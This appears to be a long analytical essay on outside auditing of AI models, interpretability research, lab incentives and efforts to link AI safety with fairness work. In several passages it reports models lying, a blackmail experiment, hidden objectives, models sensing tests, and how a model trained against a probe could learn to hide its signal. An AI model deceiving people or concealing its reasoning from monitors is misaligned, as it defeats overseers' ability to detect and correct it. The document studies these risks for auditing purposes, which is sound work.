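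Grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose the bank's model answers "lend" or "refuse" without reasoning first, and refuses a certain applicant half the time. An auditor with black-box access has to estimate that figure by running the application repeatedly. After 100 runs, her estimate has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If she can see the model's probabilities, a single run is enough. White-box access goes further because it lets her test causes inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested.

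Companies have real reasons to limit access. Someone with the weights could steal the model, and Goyal and colleagues note that researchers with much less access have extracted training data and worked out characteristics of models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and companies could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

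Outsiders with more access often received documents and answers. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider can use such evidence to check a company's reasoning, but she can't check a claim about what a model's activations represent unless she trusts the company's own measurements.

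Companies can also decline to take part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The UK AI Security Institute did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but Anthropic made the decision in both cases.

The claim that only laboratories can inspect their strongest models is therefore largely right, and it supports the claim about who chooses the questions. Moller cites a 2023 report which found that researchers without access to a model's internals abandon questions that require that access and settle for testing the model from the outside.

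### Two proposals for auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as their models, with access to model internals, training processes, records of decisions and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels, with the depth of an audit depending on how much confidence it is supposed to provide. They recommend the first level, which matches the best practice of 2025, for all developers of leading models. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers reach this level soon.

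The top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, as opposed to the model, only at the fourth level. Until then, an auditor who reports that a company found no hidden objective has to assume, to some degree, that the company was honest about its search.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in auditing too. Goyal and colleagues, who are academics, ask whether auditors need as much access as they request. They trained small networks to do three kinds of audit and varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network.

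In the first audit, the network estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. When the auditing network was large enough, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. An auditor who suspects the bank of treating two neighbourhoods differently should ask for more test applications before asking for activations.

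The second audit looked for a dishonest developer, such as a bank that receives an auditor's application and returns the model's answer to a different one. When the auditing network saw only "lend" or "refuse", it detected the swap no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the model's raw score and then its hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7. The researchers had chosen substitutes that were hard to detect, so less carefully chosen ones might be easier to catch.

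In the third audit, the network looked for lies told by four open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Here a little access was worth a lot:

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A company could therefore give an auditor activations from one layer and keep the rest private, with little loss on this task.

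But the auditing networks were trained on lies that the researchers had instructed the models to tell. On other kinds of lie, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, performance on two of the models fell to about chance, and access to hidden layers made it worse. The networks may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective would face a similar problem, because she would have no examples of it to train on.

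Goyal and colleagues propose that auditing rules specify access, data and computing power together, because an auditor can sometimes make up for a lack of one with more of another. This is sensible for fairness audits. For audits that look for hidden objectives, it is unknown how much of one would make up for a lack of another, and the study did not test what auditors could do with weights or training data.

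### Will embedded evaluators see internals?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic and could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the first of these evaluators. It described access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators observe models during training and question staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

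According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations over publication said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, because they feared the reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

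On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

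The terms, as Reuters reports them, put model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information off limits, but do not mention weights or activations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason.

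The restriction probably rules out full white-box access, because anyone who can examine a model's weights can work out much of its architecture. METR might still receive activations from one layer, or ask Anthropic's staff to run a test and report the result. It could use a probe either way, but tracing a circuit would be much harder without knowing how the parts of the network connect.

METR's team may learn more from the training process, since success in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game depended heavily on access to training data.

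Who pays the evaluators also matters. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funds should eventually cover the work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

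Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't choose its regulator. No law appears to stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

### Presenting the danger and the cure

Moller's most original argument is that laboratories make two claims when they write about nearly every major finding. The first is empirical, for instance that a certain mechanism exists. The second is that the system can therefore be understood, and that readers should trust the people who found the mechanism to say whether the system is under control.

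Moller's main example is Anthropic, which showed that a model could keep a hidden behaviour through safety training and later published probes that detect such behaviour. She acknowledges that research programmes normally develop this way. But she argues that the sequence also conveys to the public that the worst dangers lie where only insiders can look, and that the insiders are already building tools to deal with them.

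She also mentions a "Try Claude" button above a post on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. That is weaker evidence, because the same button appears above Anthropic's announcements about evaluators and seems to be part of the website's standard header.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks more closely at how AI companies write, but its argument does not concern interpretability. It compares two essays from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei. Both are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Barkett finds that both essays treat AGI as inevitable and absorb admissions of risk into an optimistic story. He says both also make their companies seem indispensable to a good outcome without naming them as businesses, which he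 calls "implicit indispensability".

The two companies compete and have different cultures, so Barkett thinks the similarity reflects the position they share. He accepts that imitation or market pressure may explain part of it, and that his method cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Two essays by chief executives are also weak evidence about technical papers. A similar study of how laboratories describe their interpretability results would test Moller's claim much more directly.

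In 2023, Anthropic asked for public funding of outside research, which counts against the claim that it presents itself as uniquely qualified. However, it suggested that outsiders work on smaller models, which would have left the strongest ones to companies like itself.

### Interpretability as an argument against rules

The claim that laboratories use this research to resist outside control has the least direct support. In the best-documented case, which Sharkey and colleagues criticise in their survey, Andreessen Horowitz falsely stated that the black-box problem was solved. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, not a laboratory, but the head of one laboratory, Mistral, endorsed much the same claim.

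Anthropic argued from the opposite premise in 2023, when it opposed a requirement that models be interpretable. A company can therefore argue against rules whether the research succeeds or fails. But Anthropic also asked for mandatory outside testing, which a laboratory trying to escape all outside control would be unlikely to do.

Laboratories could resist regulation more subtly by persuading governments that only laboratories know enough to supervise AI. Barkett cites Ferretti's (2021) argument that companies have obtained so much self-regulation partly by presenting themselves this way. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that a regulator can't really enforce anything if the only people able to audit a system work for the company being regulated. This is a good reason to train and pay independent experts, but it isn't evidence that laboratories study model internals to keep regulators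 away. Neither Moller nor Barkett documents a laboratory citing a finding about internals as a reason to be exempted from a rule.

### What the laboratories can say in reply

Laboratories have published results that show weaknesses in their own methods, including Google DeepMind's on sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's on how often circuit tracing fails. Both companies have also released tools that outsiders can use on open-weight models. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from laboratory staff such as Neel Nanda.

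This is strong evidence that the research is not just marketing. It has less bearing on who holds power, because a researcher can be completely candid about a method's failures while the company still decides who may inspect the model and whether to release it.

Academics can also work without a laboratory's permission by using open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the largest with 72 billion parameters. But their results varied a lot between models. Full access raised the AUROC for detecting lies by 0.21 on Mistral's model and by 0.08 on Google's, so it isn't safe to assume that either result applies to a closed model.

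A motive also does not refute a finding, as Moller accepts. She has a motive too, since her essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a publication she founded on this subject, but that is no reason to dismiss her argument. A company's motive does give readers a reason to check its results and to ask which ones it left out.

### Evidence that would be costly to fake

Moller's account is hard to test by looking at whether laboratories publish good or bad news, because either could serve a company's interests. A reassuring result suggests that the company has its model under control, and an alarming one suggests that the public needs the company's expertise. Better evidence would be whether laboratories do things that a self-serving programme would avoid.

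Independent replication is one of these. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's blackmail experiment on an open-weight model, which would test the method but not the finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check the finding, they would need access to Sonnet's activations and permission to alter them. They should also choose some of the prompts, in case Anthropic's happened to work unusually well.

A delayed release would be even more convincing, because it costs a company money. The blackmail result came too late to affect the original decision to release Sonnet 4.5. No laboratory appears to have publicly reported delaying a model because of something it found in the model's internals. Laboratories may be ignoring such findings or quietly fixing the problems, or their methods may not yet have found anything serious enough.

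Readers also need to know about searches that failed. If a method gives a clear answer a quarter of the time, four published successes may represent 16 attempts, and someone who saw only the four would badly overestimate how often the method works. METR's team at Anthropic could investigate failed searches without learning anything about the model's architecture. It could record how often staff searched a model's internals before a release, what they found, and whether the findings changed any decision. METR's agreement lets it publish findings about the company's practices, subject to redactions that METR can dispute.

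## Can one research programme serve both accountability and safety?

An evaluator at an AI lab might find something in a model's internals that would matter to an applicant who was refused a loan. The applicant is more likely to benefit from that finding if people who study deception and people who study unfair decisions work on some of the same problems, but the two groups currently seldom write papers together.

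Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how little the two fields overlap. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10 per cent both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

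It is unclear how the calculation treated authors who worked in both fields. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their group. These figures imply that for every 100 collaborations between the groups, there were 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, stayed within a group. The three percentages are therefore consistent if the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, it excluded the people most likely to connect the two fields.

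Another headline result, that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, is weaker than the abstract suggests. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few prolific people connect most of this network whatever they work on.

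The study also can't measure the divide between explaining decisions and studying internals, because its safety list includes both "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability", so a paper on explaining loan refusals could count as safety research. Researchers who never write papers together may still read each other's work. The study is good evidence of a social gap between two broad fields, but the size of the gap is less certain.

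Roytburg and Miller trace the gap to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that worrying about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers object that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller suggest, among other remedies, using mechanistic methods for the audits that ethics researchers want.

### Wider definitions of safety

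Other writers have tried to bring accountability and safety together by redefining safety. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that a purely technical agenda could not deal with AI's dangers. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The same year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. In "AI safety for everyone" (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research and found that much of it concerned practical problems with current systems. They argued against equating safety with preventing existential catastrophe.

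None of these proposals would much change the work of researchers who study internals. Lazar and Nelson's question bears on who decides what a probe should detect. In Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, a probe of the bank's model would belong mostly to the first layer, while the loan officers' habit of following the model would belong to the second. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh already count interpretability as safety work. A broader definition may make joint projects easier to fund and publish, but it isn't evidence that a finding about internals is useful for both purposes. Projects that have tried to serve both are a better source of evidence.

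### Editing out hiring bias

The best example so far is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which applies tools from safety research to discrimination in job applications. Marks also helped organise the 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched for a planted objective.

Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias when it screened candidates. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a candidate who was Black or white, male or female. Interview rates hardly differed between groups when the prompt was simple and included an instruction against bias. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap between Black and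 white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small 24B. The gap reached 6 to 9 points for leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

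Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' justifications for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. This result extends the experiments with planted hints to a bias that models picked up in ordinary training.

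To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks recorded the average activations for each group on a separate set of invented cases. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race or gender. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For each set of activations v, the edit computes

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups average 5 and 1 along it, so b is 3. A candidate with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.8, 2.4) and a score of 3. Every other candidate, including one who started at 1, also ends up with a score of 3, but differences in other directions remain.

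The edit usually cut the gap to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black, a case where hiding names would not have helped. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks examined stated reasons in commercial models but could edit only open models, so they did not show both results in the same model. They compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

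It is still a success for joint work, and it would score well on actionability because it specifies a change to the model and tests whether the change works. But Karvonen and Marks used the internals only to fix the bias. They found it by comparing outputs for paired résumés, which anyone with black-box access could do, and they had to know which groups to compare before they could calculate a direction. The bank could use the same method to stop its model from penalising long letters if it already suspected that length mattered, but not to discover an objective that nobody had thought of.

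### Showing users what a chatbot assumes about them

Applicants do not see Karvonen and Marks's edit. By contrast, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard for ordinary users that sits beside a chatbot. It shows how the chatbot's internals appear to represent the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

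The readings come from probes on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. Chen and colleagues specified the attributes of imaginary users and had language models write 13,900 conversations with them. After each conversation, they added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained a probe on the activations at the end of that phrase. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

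Users can also change the assumptions, and the system then shifts the chatbot's activations. When Chen and colleagues set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and, after he changed his status to low, got one for only eight days. A woman who got better answers when she set her gender to male said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't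 actually match my profile".

These people found biases the researchers had not anticipated, which is a good argument for letting the public look for biases too. But most of them were students or researchers, and seven worried about privacy.

It is less certain what the probes were reading. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs predict the property by themselves, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The useful measure is

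(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.95, the user's wording alone gives 0.93, and the best possible score is 0.98. The probe has gained 0.02 of the 0.05 available beyond the wording, or 40 per cent. Garg compared the results of four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with a floor based on the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot forms an internal representation of its user. Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, and its findings need confirmation.

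The altered answers are separate evidence that Garg's objection doesn't undermine. They show that the chatbot responds to changes along these directions, though not that it normally relies on them. One man saw the dashboard label him female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the label matched the chatbot's behaviour even though it was wrong about him.

A later display describes the chatbot instead of the user, which is closer to safety researchers' concerns. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, tracked six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity, during a conversation. In a randomised study of 246 people, those who saw a display predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better, by about a third of a standard deviation. A display that updated at each turn worked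 better than a fixed one by a similar margin. The displays also reduced overconfidence.

Karny and colleagues checked their scores against prompts written to produce each trait at a level from 1 to 10. The wording of the prompts alone might have predicted those levels well, so Garg's comparison would be worth running here.

Better predictions may not lead people to act differently. *Neural Transparency* (2025) studied people designing their own chatbots. Those who saw a display of predicted traits tried 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

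The loan applicant would not see these displays, because she never talks to the bank's model. The bank could show her how its model seemed to represent her, for instance as having little education. She could correct that, provided the reading of the model was accurate.

### Internal findings as audit evidence

An auditor could look at such readings on the applicant's behalf. In the position paper *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that developers should design models with auditors, certifiers and insurers in mind. For example, a model might keep a permanent log that links each decision to the components behind it. They concede that current methods don't scale to the leading models, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny.

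Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested one way this could happen. The experiment used 60 passages from AGORA, the database of AI policy documents. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote a report on what each passage required. Yoo always gave it the passage but varied the other evidence across ten conditions, which produced 600 reports.

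The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included labels from a sparse autoencoder and lists of words that the middle layers favoured. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored the reports for four of the conditions from 1 to 5:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
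|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence (9.7 items per report compared with 10.1). Of the 60 reports based on wrong evidence, 39 had largely correct conclusions but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions made sense would have missed the misuse.

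Combining the notes with internal evidence produced the most useful reports, but the combination contained seven times as many items as the notes alone, so the improvement may be due to the larger amount of evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that human auditors would make the same mistake. Internal evidence was also of little use in it, because a report on what a law requires can rely on the text of the law. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would have no such text, so internal evidence might be more valuable, but evidence from the wrong model or the wrong run would also be harder to notice. Yoo's control would be easy to adopt in real audits. Someone could occasionally slip in evidence from another case and see whether the auditor objects.

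Evidence from the right case can also be mistaken. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how a network had learned a mathematical operation. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods too different for their results to be compared. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

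Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing findings after publication and post failed replications and small corrections. The community would turn what it learned into guidelines, such as following a probe result with a causal test, or trying several sets of altered prompts when using activation patching. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if one of those assumptions failed.

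A court or bank that had relied on a finding could use such warnings to reopen the decisions based on it. But the platform does not yet have the active users it needs, and Lan and colleagues caution against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. The platform would hold researchers to account for their claims, but a company that used a discredited method would still answer only to whoever regulates it.

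### Where the aims conflict

A person who challenges a decision needs to examine the evidence behind it, but a safety team may want to keep its detection methods private because publishing them could make them less effective. A developer who knows how a probe works could train a model until the probe stops raising alarms. The model might then have learned to hide the signal, much as models penalised for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out. Descriptions of the method could also end up in the training data of later models. A live display of the probe's warnings carries a more immediate risk, since someone trying to provoke harmful behaviour could reword a request until the warning disappeared.

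Secrecy can harm safety too. Outsiders can question the dashboard's probes because Chen and colleagues published how the probes worked. If they had kept this secret, outsiders would have had only the impressive accuracy figures.

A partial solution is to publish a method's design and error rates but withhold the exact probe and test prompts from the developer whose model is being examined. Sengupta and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "bounded opacity", in which people's access depends on their role. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets resembles this, and it requires the applicant to trust a court or regulator to examine the withheld information properly.

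The two aims also require different amounts of evidence. A safety team can act on an alarm that is usually false if checking it takes little effort, but a court could not reasonably hold a bank liable based on the same alarm.

A finding about a model's disposition also does not give any individual a remedy. Suppose an investigation shows that the bank's model penalises long letters, and that this causes 40 of every 1,000 refusals. The developer has good reason to fix the model. But from this finding alone, a refused applicant can learn only that they have a 4 per cent chance of being one of the 40, and the other 960 would have been refused anyway.

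The bank could find out which group she belongs to by rerunning her application with a shorter letter, which doesn't require access to internals. Race is harder to remove from an application, because a model may infer it from a name, a college, an address or a style of writing. The bank could instead apply an edit like Karvonen and Marks's to the model, rerun her application and see whether the recommendation changed. The result would be evidence about her case, but not proof, because the edit might miss some of the bias or affect the model in other ways.

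The same edit could make past decisions harder to challenge. If the developer repaired the model and deleted the old version, nobody could run the comparison for people the old version had refused. The bank would need to keep the biased model and the original applications for as long as those people could still bring a claim.
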